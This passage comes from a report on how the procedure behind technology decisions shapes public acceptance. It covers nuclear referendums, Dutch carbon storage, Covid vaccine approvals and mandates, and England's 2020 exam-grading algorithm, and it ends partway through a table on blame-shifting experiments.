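Italy has held two referendums on nuclear power, each after an accident abroad. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians approved three proposals that removed legal supports for nuclear power, on a turnout of 65%, and the country closed its plants. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, about 94% voted against a government plan to build new ones. The results held for decades, but in September 2026 the Italian Senate approved a return to nuclear power.

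### Barendrecht: a project imposed from above

Residents of Barendrecht, a Dutch town near Rotterdam, never voted on the plan to store carbon dioxide under their town. Shell wanted to capture the carbon dioxide from its refinery and store it in two nearly empty gas fields, to demonstrate a technology that the government wanted for its climate policy. The national government selected the project for a subsidy. The town council opposed it, and angry residents filled the public meetings.

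In late 2009 the ministers for economic affairs and the environment approved the plan over the council's objections. A new government cancelled it in November 2010, with the minister citing the long delay and the complete lack of local support. In 2011 the government also ruled out storage elsewhere under Dutch land, and developers turned to gas fields under the North Sea.

A minister can cancel what a predecessor approved, so an executive mandate can be the least durable procedure, even when it rests on a proper legal power. In Austria and Sweden, by contrast, governments that wanted to depart from a referendum result spent years looking for a way to do it, or moved in small steps.

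It is much less clear that the procedure caused the opposition. Residents would have lived above the gas, while Shell and the climate benefited. For *It's Not Only About Safety* (2012), the Dutch psychologist Bart Terwel and two colleagues surveyed 811 residents. They objected for several reasons, including the effect on house prices and the way the authorities had made the decision. Skitka's theory predicts that people who already disliked the project would also find fault with the process.

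A referendum would not have solved the problem either. A vote in Barendrecht would almost certainly have stopped the project. A national vote might have approved it, but then millions of people living far from the gas fields, rather than two ministers, would have overruled the town. Switzerland had a similar conflict over nuclear waste. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected plans for a waste repository in 1995 and 2002, and the national parliament then removed the cantons' power to veto one.

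### Experiments on carbon storage and nuclear waste

Terwel and colleagues had also run experiments on carbon storage, published as *Voice in Political Decision-Making* in 2010, the year the government cancelled the Barendrecht project. They told Dutch students about decisions on carbon storage policy and varied which interest groups had been able to give their views beforehand.

In the first of three experiments, students trusted the decision-maker more and were more willing to accept the decision when groups with different interests had been heard than when the decision-maker had acted alone. In the second, hearing both sides produced more trust and acceptance than hearing only one. In the third, the importance of giving the general public a say depended on how much the students knew about carbon storage.

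In all of the research on voice described earlier, people had something to say themselves or at least imagined that they did. Here the effect appeared among people who were only watching. This is encouraging for expert agencies, which can hold a hearing for a few organizations much more easily than for a whole population. But the second experiment suggests that agencies may gain little from listening if they listen mainly to the industry they regulate.

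In *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management* (2008), Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that when an environmental risk issue was important to people, the fairness of the procedure was inconsequential to how they reacted to the decision. In their account, people trust authorities who seem to share their values. Someone who cares deeply about an issue can tell from the decision itself whether the authority shares their values, and so has little need to consider the procedure.

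The two findings are compatible if they differ because the issue mattered more to one group than to the other. A student reading about carbon storage policy doesn't live above a gas field and probably has no settled opinion, so the procedure is one of the few things the student can use to judge the policy. Residents of Barendrecht did live above a gas field and had already made up their minds. If Earle and Siegrist are right, equal hearings would have helped the Dutch government less in Barendrecht, where it needed support, than in the rest of the country.

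*The Process Matters* (Pius Krütli and colleagues, 2012), a Swiss study of where to put a nuclear waste repository, found that people gave a fair process more weight than a fair distribution of the burden when they weighed different aspects of the siting decision. This is hard to reconcile with Earle and Siegrist, since few local issues matter more to people than nuclear waste.

The question people faced may explain this result. Switzerland already has nuclear waste and must put it somewhere, so people are mostly asked where it should go, not whether it should exist. Even when every outcome is bad, they can still ask for a fair choice. The Indonesian villages, where voting helped more than in Sweden, were also choosing among options rather than between yes and no. People may also overrate the importance of procedure when researchers ask them to weigh it in the abstract. Voters in Nidwalden,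 who had a real site to consider, rejected it twice.

These studies share the main limitation of the Swedish experiments. Participants judged plans and were not told about any outcome, such as a carbon dioxide leak or a repository that had worked for thirty years.

### What the history cannot show

The real cases also don't show how voters react when a technology they approved later harms them. Zwentendorf and the Barendrecht project never started, and Taiwan has not yet reopened a reactor. Sweden is the only one of the four where people accepted the technology in a vote and then lived with it for decades, but its reactors have never had a serious accident.

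Politicians also don't choose their referendums at random. Kreisky called his because the parties could no longer agree. If governments hold votes mainly when support is near 50%, a three-point shift in public opinion is enough to reverse the majority, while a policy with 80% support would easily keep its majority after the same shift. Questions that go to a referendum would then seem to come back more often than questions that ministers or agencies decide, even if voting had no effect on how settled they were. The experiments on turnout and majority size also found that people feel less bound by a close result.

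We can also overestimate the effect of a vote. Other factors may help explain why Austria's ban has lasted nearly fifty years. Austria has a lot of hydroelectric power and never had a working nuclear industry to defend the technology, and the Chernobyl accident happened just after the attempt to reverse the ban had failed.

Finland, like Sweden, ran reactors and had fallout from Chernobyl, but it has never held a national referendum on nuclear power. Its parliament rejected a fifth reactor in 1993 and approved one in 2002, so Finnish policy turned away from nuclear power and came back, much as Swedish policy did. This is some evidence that Sweden's reversals had little to do with having voted, but it isn't strong, because the countries differ in other relevant ways. For example, Finland had bought two of its reactors from the Soviet Union.

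## Covid-19 vaccines: regulators, politicians and mandates

The nuclear votes differed in country, plant and year as well as in procedure, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure. Covid-19 vaccines allow a cleaner comparison because, in several experiments, researchers described the same vaccine to everyone and changed only how or when officials approved it. In the United States, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine also received two different approvals eight months apart.

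### Two routes through one agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, can license a vaccine or authorize it for emergency use. To get a license, usually called full approval, the manufacturer must show that the vaccine is safe, pure and potent. An emergency use authorization lets people use an unlicensed product. According to *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2022), the FDA can grant one only if it finds that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The manufacturer must then keep collecting data to get full approval.

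The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and fully approved it for people aged 16 and over on August 23, 2021, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *FDA Gives Full Approval to Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). The FDA still required the company to run more studies of heart inflammation after vaccination.

Some scientists had opposed the emergency route from the start. *COVID-19 vaccines*, a critical history of the policy, reports that the vaccine developer Peter Hotez called that route "a substandard or lesser review" in September 2020. Ashish Jha, who later ran the White House Covid response, argued that vaccines need a higher standard than treatments because healthy people take them.

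The European Union used a conditional marketing authorization, which has stricter formal requirements. The manufacturer must meet the EU's normal standards for safety, efficacy and quality, but may supply some of the data later. American and European regulators nonetheless each took 21 days to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, while British regulators took eight.

In both American routes, an expert agency makes the decision, so comparing them shows how much people care about the thoroughness of the agency's review. The evidence on politicians concerns their endorsements of vaccines and public suspicion that they rushed the agency.

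### Approval compared with efficacy and side effects

Kreps, Prasad and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 1,971 American adults in July 2020, before any vaccine was available (*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). Each person saw five pairs of imaginary vaccines, chose one or neither from each pair, and rated how likely they were to take each vaccine on its own. The vaccines varied at random in seven features, including the type of FDA approval and who recommended them. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

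| Change in the vaccine | Chance of choosing it | Share willing to take it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 | +9 |
| 70% efficacy instead of 50% | +7 | +5 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | +4 |
| Protection for five years instead of one | +5 | +2 |
| Full approval instead of emergency authorization | +3 | +2 |
| Recommended by the CDC instead of Donald Trump | +9 | +7 |
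| Recommended by the World Health Organization instead of Trump | +6 | +5 |
| Recommended by Joe Biden instead of Trump | +2 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |

People valued full approval about as much as seven or eight extra percentage points of efficacy. Having a recommendation come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, instead of the president mattered more to them than a hundredfold fall in the risk of hospitalization or death. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese vaccine than an American one.

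These comparisons depend on the ranges the researchers chose. Efficacy looks important partly because they varied it by 40 points, and it would have looked much less important if they had compared 85% with 90%. They also presented the efficacy and risks as settled facts. In real life, people don't start with those facts, and one reason to care about a thorough review is that it makes the figures more believable. The 3 points may therefore understate how much the type of approval matters.

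Angerer and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave people less information about the vaccine and more about the procedure. In March and April 2021, they asked 2,030 German adults about the same imaginary vaccine, with 90% efficacy, but varied the type and length of its approval.

| Type of approval | Days from application to approval | Would take the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization | 5 | 46% |
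| Emergency use authorization | 20 | 52% |
| More thorough accelerated authorization | 20 | 65% |
| More thorough accelerated authorization | 150 | 61% |

When the review took 20 days, the more thorough procedure raised willingness by 13 points and trust in the vaccine by 12 points. It also raised the amount people said they would pay for a dose from about €26 to €34. Lengthening a short, less thorough review helped only a little, and under the more thorough procedure 150 days did no better than 20. An agency that wants to reassure people therefore seems to gain more from examining more evidence than from taking longer.

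The effects hardly differed by party support, age or income. However, the European regulator had used the more thorough procedure for Germans' own vaccines, while the American and British regulators had used the emergency route. Some respondents may have preferred the more thorough procedure because it was familiar, just as Americans preferred American vaccines.

### An approval before the election

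In 2020, many Americans worried that President Trump would push the FDA to approve a vaccine before the November 3 presidential election. Scott Bokemper, a political scientist at Yale, and colleagues tested what such an approval would do. *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (Cummings, 2020) describes their two experiments, both on nationally representative samples.

In the first study, respondents considered a vaccine approved on October 27, November 10 or December 15. About 30% said they would take it within three months if it was approved a week after the election. The share was 4.2 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 14%, if it was approved a week before. Among Democrats, the share fell by 8.2 points, or a quarter.

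An approval just before the election probably made people less willing to get the vaccine because they suspected that the agency had acted for the president's benefit. Extra time for the review doesn't explain the difference well. Moving the approval from October 27 to November 10 added two weeks and raised willingness by 4.2 points, while moving it from November 10 to December 15 added five weeks and raised it by only 1.7. Nothing else about the vaccine changed.

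The second experiment fixed the date and varied who spoke for or against the vaccine. Respondents were 14.1 percentage points more willing to take it when Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, endorsed it than when Trump did, which implies a rise from roughly 22% to 36%. Whether Trump praised or criticized the vaccine made no significant difference on average.

Trump's endorsement raised confidence among Republicans about as much as Fauci's did, but sharply lowered it among Democrats. Fauci's endorsement raised confidence in every group, but its effect was four times larger among Democrats than among Republicans. An endorsement by Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, affected only Democrats.

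Bokemper and colleagues compared Fauci with Trump, so their 14.1-point difference combines Fauci's positive effect with Trump's negative one. *Endorsements vs. information* reports a similar experiment from October 2020 that included a group who read no endorsement. Compared with that group, Fauci's endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points and Trump's lowered them by 9.2. More than half of the 14.7-point gap between the two men therefore came from people's reaction against Trump. When both endorsed the vaccine, Fauci's support canceled out the harm from Trump's.

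Public opinion also changed outside the experiments. According to *Does policy uncertainty boost vaccine hesitancy*, Americans became much more reluctant to take a vaccine between late August and early October 2020, and the plausible triggers all involved the FDA and the election. Reluctance rose mainly among the people who had trusted the government and vaccines most, as the frustration effect would predict. Black Americans' confidence did not recover.

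Warnings from their own side's politicians may also have taught Democrats to distrust an early approval. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* quotes David Axelrod, a former adviser to President Obama, asking of a vaccine rushed out before the election, "who will have confidence in taking it?"

In October 2020 the FDA published its requirements for authorizing a Covid vaccine, including about two months of follow-up for at least half of the people in the trial. This made authorization before the election very unlikely. The FDA authorized the first vaccine five weeks after the vote, so nobody saw how Americans would have reacted to an authorization in October.

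Experts don't always persuade people better than politicians do. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in which a video of Trump raised unvaccinated Trump voters' intentions to get vaccinated, though the result was only just statistically significant. A public health expert's message had no measurable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful one. An executive mandate may therefore win over the leader's own supporters, including people an agency can't persuade, while putting off the other party's supporters.

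### What full approval changed

In a June 2021 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization, about half of the unvaccinated Americans who wanted to "wait and see" said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine that August. KION's *Full FDA approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact* reports that the average number of Pfizer doses a day rose by 16% in the eleven days after the approval, from 575,000 to 668,000.

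Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, estimated how many people would have been vaccinated without full FDA approval. They projected the trend from the 30 days before approval, using British vaccinations to adjust for wider changes, and stopped just before President Biden announced vaccine mandates on September 9. Americans received about 3.5 million (36%) more doses than projected. But first doses were 1.2 million (16%) lower than projected, while doses that completed a course were 77% higher.

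If full approval had persuaded people who were waiting for it, first doses should have risen. Bailey and Wilson suggest that it may instead have encouraged people to get a second dose they had put off. A simpler explanation is the timing of first doses. More Americans had started getting vaccinated in late July and early August as the Delta variant spread, and their second doses were due three or four weeks later. This would have raised second doses around the end of August even if the FDA had done nothing. A projection based on only 30 earlier days can easily miss this delayed increase.

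Contemporary Pediatrics' *Did FDA approval impact COVID-19 vaccine acceptance?* describes an online poll that also found no surge in vaccination after the approval. People had often said they were holding back because the vaccine lacked approval but, as with the Swedish parents who judged their council's process by its result, the reason they gave may not have been the real one. By then, the public had also watched the vaccine in use for eight months, so approval added little to what people thought they knew.

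Full approval made it easier for employers to require vaccination. The Pentagon said it would make the vaccine mandatory for service members after the approval, according to the American Medical Association's article *What FDA's full approval of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine means*. The procedure therefore changed what institutions were willing to require, even though it seems to have changed few individuals' minds.

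### When the agencies stopped a vaccine

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Six women, among nearly seven million recipients, had developed rare blood clots. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later, after a safety review. Here, unlike in the nuclear accidents abroad, the authorized product itself had harmed people, and the body that authorized it responded.

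Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine dropped immediately after the FDA paused its use. Hogberg (2021), in *Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson vaccine plummets after FDA pause*, reports a YouGov poll in which the share of people who considered it safe fell from 52% to 37%. In *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor*, Hamel, Lopes and colleagues (2021) surveyed Americans during and just after the pause and found that 46% were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% each for Pfizer and Moderna.

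The same agency authorized all three vaccines through the same emergency procedure. Confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine still fell once people had seen harm from it, and confidence in the other two did not fall to the same level. Most people seem to have judged each vaccine largely by what it did.

The pause did not stop the vaccination campaign either. In Hamel and colleagues' survey, the share of adults who had received a dose or wanted one as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April. Among women, whom the clots mostly affected, it rose from 61% to 66%. But 92% of the women who were not ready to get vaccinated right away worried about serious side effects, up from 77% a month earlier.

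Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, analyzed online surveys of 89,083 American adults from before, during and after the vaccine pause. Among the unvaccinated, the share who were hesitant or opposed grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 percentage points a day during it, and then stopped growing. These figures are hard to interpret because willing people kept getting vaccinated, which left a more reluctant group behind.

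Hesitant people made up about 42% of all respondents, including the vaccinated, before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterward. These figures multiply the unvaccinated share in each period by the hesitant share among the unvaccinated. By this rough measure, the pause hardly changed the share of Americans who were hesitant.

In a later survey, Salmon and colleagues described the pause to 34,284 people and asked how it affected them. Their answers depended heavily on whether they already trusted the CDC. The researchers asked only unvaccinated respondents about other vaccines.

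| Reaction to the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13% | 52% |
| More willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 22% | 64% |

This seems to fit the softening prediction. People who trusted the authority tended to see the pause as proof that someone was checking, while people who distrusted the authority thought the pause confirmed their fears. In a poll reported in PR Newswire's *New Poll*, 53% called the pause a good example of rigorous monitoring, and 29% called it a good example of why the vaccines might be unsafe.

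But people who liked vaccines probably trusted the CDC more to begin with, and would have interpreted bad news more generously whoever had approved the vaccine. The survey may also exaggerate the reactions, because people who never intended to get vaccinated can easily tell an interviewer that the latest news has put them off. In this survey, 43% of unvaccinated people said that the pause made them less willing to take a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, whereas only 7% of unvaccinated people in Hamel and colleagues' survey said that the news had made them less likely to want any Covid vaccine.

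### Voluntary and enforced measures

Approving a vaccine allows people to take it, while a mandate limits their freedom to refuse it. In spring 2020, Schmelz (*Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, 2020) asked 4,799 Germans how far they would agree to adopt five measures if the government strongly recommended them, and how far if it made them compulsory and checked compliance. The measures were vaccination, masks, limits on travel, limits on personal contacts, and a phone app to warn users of possible infection.

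Enforcement never substantially increased agreement. It made no clear difference for masks and travel, and it reduced agreement for vaccination, contacts and the app. The drop was largest for the app. Full agreement to use it fell from 36% if it was voluntary to 18% if it was compulsory, and complete refusal rose from 22% to 41%.

Economists call this crowding out, which happens when pressure or payment weakens people's own motivation to do something. Schmelz suggests that enforcing a measure may make a government appear to distrust its citizens, stop people from thinking about what a good citizen ought to do, or make them resent losing control over their lives. The effect was stronger among people who distrusted the government and weaker among those who had grown up in communist East Germany, particularly the older ones, who had lived with compulsory vaccination and surveillance.

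The survey asked about both versions side by side, which invites people to give different answers. It also measured agreement, and some people who dislike a rule will still obey it. Schmelz's best evidence that the answers reflected behavior comes from the app, which the government launched as a voluntary measure in June 2020. Within six weeks, about 37% of people with a suitable phone had downloaded it, close to the 36% who had fully agreed to use it.

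Schmelz and the economist Samuel Bowles questioned the Germans again during the second wave of the pandemic. In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, they report that opposition to compulsory vaccination had grown, while support for voluntary vaccination had held up. They argue that an early mandate can make some willing people unwilling and, because people tend to copy those around them, this can make others less willing too.

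In a later paper, *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles accept that mandates may damage trust, especially if a government had promised not to impose them. But they add that the vaccinated majority may lose trust in a government that does too little against the virus. A mandate affects both groups, so a survey of the unwilling alone would overstate the political damage.

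### The Swiss votes on the Covid law

Switzerland is the only country that repeatedly put its pandemic law to a direct vote. Parliament passed the Covid-19 Act in September 2020, and it took effect immediately. Opponents then collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and did so twice more when parliament amended the law.

| Vote | Main subject | "Yes" votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The government's emergency powers and aid to businesses | 60% | 60% |
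| November 2021 | Changes including the Covid certificate | 62% | 66% |
| June 2023 | Extending parts of the law | 62% | 43% |

The certificate showed that its holder had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. It put pressure on people to get vaccinated without making vaccination compulsory. By November 2021 people needed a certificate to enter a restaurant, so many voters had lived under the rules before they voted on them, whereas authorization usually comes first.

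The "no" share stayed close to 40% throughout, so neither the votes nor the experience seems to have done much to reconcile the losers. We can't tell from the totals whether individual opponents changed their minds, because the questions differed and many people who voted in 2021 stayed at home in 2023. After their first defeat, the organizers kept using referendums to fight the law. Research on repeated losses would lead us to expect opponents' faith in the procedure to weaken, but these campaigners still had enough of it to ask for another vote.

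### Taking a vaccine and living with software

Nearly all the vaccine experiments measured whether people would take a product themselves. People who distrust a vaccine can usually refuse it, though they face consequences where there is a mandate. Someone who calls an ambulance can't refuse to let the state's software handle the call. People who distrust the software have to complain, vote against the governor or drive to the hospital themselves, and a survey of willingness to use it would miss these responses. The vaccine results apply more directly to AI products that people choose, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice.

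The German contact app falls between the two because it was software whose value depended on how many people used it. If people react similarly to dispatch software, a governor who orders it into service would face more opposition than one who lets callers ask for a human dispatcher. But the reaction against the app may have come partly from the demand for personal movement data, not from enforcement alone.

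Agency independence seems likely to matter for AI too, because people needed no medical knowledge to suspect that an approval just before an election was political. The size of the effect is harder to predict for AI. In 2020 Americans already had strong and opposite feelings about Trump and his handling of the pandemic, and a governor who is little known nationally might not put off opponents or win over supporters as much.

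The Johnson & Johnson pause also depended on regulators recognizing the harm. The clots were unusual because they came with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, and doctors could link them to a recent injection. But emergency patients often die even when the ambulance arrives on time, so an agency might need months of records to tell whether the software had caused extra deaths. Manufacturers also change software more often than vaccines, so the version an agency pauses may not be the one it tested.

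## England's exam-grading algorithm of 2020

On one morning in August 2020, an exam-grading algorithm in England lowered about 281,000 grades. It was working as its designers had planned, whereas nobody had intended the blood clots that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused in a few people. The algorithm had the backing of a minister, an expert regulator and a public consultation, but the government abandoned it four days later.

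The algorithm graded A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at about 18. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Economics Observatory explains that universities offer places on condition that applicants get particular grades, so a pupil whose result is one grade lower can lose a place. The algorithm was a few steps of arithmetic and involved no learning from data, which people now associate with AI.

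### From the direction to the reversal

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer exams on March 18 because of the pandemic. On March 31, in *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (Williamson, 2020), he directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to base results on teachers' judgments and to standardize them across schools. The distribution of grades was to follow, as far as possible, "a similar profile to that in previous years". A minister set the aim and an expert agency designed the method, a combination of two procedures that the experiments test separately.

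Ofqual (2020) accepted the direction on April 15 and opened a two-week public consultation. More than 12,000 people and organizations responded, and most of them broadly supported the proposals. The consultation covered the principles of the method because Ofqual had not yet chosen a model.

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, tested several grading models in April and May. In early June, schools sent in more than five million grades and rankings from teachers for A-levels and for GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. Parliament's Education Committee published its report on the arrangements on July 11.

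Pupils got their A-level results on August 13. On August 17, after a weekend of protests, Ofqual and Williamson announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. GCSE pupils got their results three days later under the new rule.

### How the model set a grade

For each subject, a school told the exam boards the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and ranked the pupils within each grade. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and of grades at B or above from 51% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because research suggests people are better at comparing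 pupils than at forecasting their grades.

For most classes, the model therefore used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils taking a subject in 2020.

1. The model starts with the school's results in that subject over three years. Of 89 earlier pupils, six got an A*, or 6.7%.
2. It then checks whether this year's pupils are stronger, using their GCSE results. Going by national patterns, 5.2% of the earlier pupils should have got an A*, compared with 6.5% of the 2020 pupils.
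3. It adds the difference of 1.3 points to the school's record, but first shrinks it to allow for pupils whose GCSE results are missing. Here 89% of the 2020 pupils had a record, so the school's predicted share of A*s is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%.
4. It gives out the grades in order of rank. Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the top three pupils get an A*.
5. Finally, the exam boards shift the grade boundaries slightly to bring national results close to the planned totals. Pupils nearest a boundary move first.

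The table shows the result for the whole class before the last step.

| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or better | Predicted for 2020 | Pupils who get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7% | 8% | Ranked 1 to 3 |
| A | 19% | 23% | Ranked 4 to 8 |
| B | 43% | 48% | Ranked 9 to 17 |
| C | 74% | 79% | Ranked 18 to 28 |
| D | 89% | 92% | Ranked 29 to 32 |
| E | 96% | 97% | Ranked 33 and 34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | Ranked 35 |

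The pupil in last place fails, even if the teacher expected a C. A pupil's own GCSE results don't help either, because the model uses them only to describe the class as a whole. So a brilliant pupil at a school where no one had ever got an A* would have struggled to get one.

FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) gives the example of a school where the adjustment cut the A* rate from 12.5% to 5.7%. The model also predicted that 2.3% of the school's pupils would fail, although none had failed in the earlier years. In a class of 30, 2.3% is 0.7 of a pupil, which rounds up to one.

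Ofqual had tested its candidate models on 2019 entries, whose real results it knew. It compared how often each model predicted the exact grade, whether it treated some groups of pupils worse, and how easily the four exam boards could run it. The chosen model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, not counting schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual argued that this was about as reliable as ordinary marking, since examiners also disagree.

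That comparison assumes that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check. "Within one grade" is also a generous standard, because it counts a B as accurate for a pupil who needed an A for university.

### Why small classes did better

A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of three pupils taking Latin. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size as the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry for the earlier years, which stays low if either number is low. A school that enters six pupils every year has six now and 18 from the three earlier years, so its size is 2 ÷ (1/6 + 1/18) = 9.

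At sizes below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the grades, and between 5 and 15 the grades combined the teachers' with the model's. At a size of 9, the teachers' grades counted for (15 − 9) ÷ (15 − 5), or 60%. By this formula, a school that entered three pupils every year kept its teachers' grades, while one that entered ten every year got only the model's.

Teachers had been generous, so pupils in small classes gained. The share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than national predictions, compared with 0.4 points for mathematics. At private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups.

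Ofqual had foreseen this. It considered lowering everyone's results to offset the generous ones in small classes, but that would have pushed pupils in large classes below what their schools' records justified, so it let results in small classes rise instead. This was a reasonable answer to a statistical problem, but the resulting pattern looked terrible in the newspapers.

Nationally, the algorithm lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. The share of grades at A or above was still 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. But pupils compared their grades with what their teachers had expected of them, so the national improvement probably consoled few of them.

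Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against poorer pupils or other groups. It reached a similar conclusion a year later, according to Education Business' *Students from poorer families not disadvantaged by summer 2020 grades* (2021). Ofqual was assessing its own work, but the finding suggests that perceived and measured fairness can differ.

### What the public thought

Most of the evidence on public opinion before results day comes from the consultation, which probably overstates the public's support. It attracted people with an interest in exams and asked them about principles before anyone could see a grade. Someone can agree that results should stay in line with earlier years and still be furious when their daughter loses a place at medical school because of that rule.

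Shortly before results day, Cuthbert (2020) warned in *A-Levels 2020* that pupils and parents wrongly believed that most grades came from their teachers. If they expected the teacher's grade, a lower one would have felt like a loss. This fits the frustration effect, although the false hope came more from this misunderstanding than from the consultation.

The evidence from after the grades came out is mostly about what people did. Pupils protested in London, and some chanted obscenities about the algorithm. Education Business reports that Ofqual changed the grades because the public lacked confidence in the approach. Neither protesters nor people who answer consultations are a random sample, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds. Many may have had no opinion until August 13.

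### Scotland and Ireland

Scotland had already used the same combination of teachers' grades and statistical adjustment, as Evagora (2020) describes in *Calculating the Estimates*. The Scottish exam authority published results on August 4, having lowered about a quarter of the teachers' grades. The pass rate for Highers, the exams that Scottish universities mainly use for admission, was 15.2 percentage points below the teachers' estimates in the poorest areas and 6.9 points below in the richest. After a week of protests, John Swinney, the Scottish education secretary, restored the teachers' grades on August 11.

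That was two days before the English results. Williamson responded by adding a new ground for appeal and keeping the algorithm. In a second direction, issued on results day, he said he was confident that the "vast majority" of students would get the grades they deserved.

Ireland had more time to react, because it was not due to release its results until September 7. In *A tale of two algorithms* (2021), Anthony Kelly describes how the British and Irish governments began with similar approaches but diverged before and after the results. About a week before the release, Ireland's education minister removed schools' past results from the model. The revised model lowered about 17% of the grades teachers had given. Burke (2020) had thought results day was highly unlikely to pass without consternation. Some pupils did go to court, but the government kept the calculated grades.

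In England, Scotland and Ireland, officials designed the grading system under a minister's authority. England lowered 39% of grades and abandoned its system after four days, Scotland lowered about 25% and abandoned its system after seven, and Ireland lowered 17% and kept its system. Three cases can't establish a rule, and Ireland had seen what happened in the other two. But the procedures were alike and the reactions differed, so how many people lost out seems to have mattered more than who made the decision.

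### Judging a decision by its result

Williamson went from defending the model on August 13 to dropping it on August 17, although the model had not changed. This can look like outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to operate on a man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

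Each student saw both versions, and some remembered their earlier answers. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The decision was rated 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than before, at 1.36 points. Even among the 44 people who thought the outcome should not count, ratings were higher after a success.

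Aiyer and colleagues also varied who had decided, which makes the experiment a small test of authorization. When the operation succeeded, people rated the decision the same whether the patient or the physician had made it. When it failed, they rated the patient's decision 0.90 and the physician's 0.45. So a bad result lowered the rating less when the person who bore the risk had made the decision. The softening prediction implies the same for a direct vote, but the comparison is limited because a patient risks only his own life, whereas a majority of voters also takes risks on behalf of the minority. Participants also rated only the decision to operate, not the operation itself.

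Outcome bias doesn't explain the public's reaction to the exam results very well. Baron and Hershey point out that it is reasonable to learn from an outcome when the decision-maker knew things the person judging the decision did not. Ofqual knew how the model worked and had the final data about a week before results day. Most families knew neither, so the grades were their first good evidence of what officials had chosen, and many decided it was a bad choice.

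The officials had less excuse. They already knew how many grades would fall, so all they learned after August 13 was how angry people were.

### Who took the blame

A minister who hands a difficult decision to a regulator may hope to hand over the blame as well. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, choose an unfair split that gave nine each to the first and second players and one each to the other two, or let the second player choose between these splits. Afterward, one of the other two players could give up a point to take as many as seven points away from the rest of the group.

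| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

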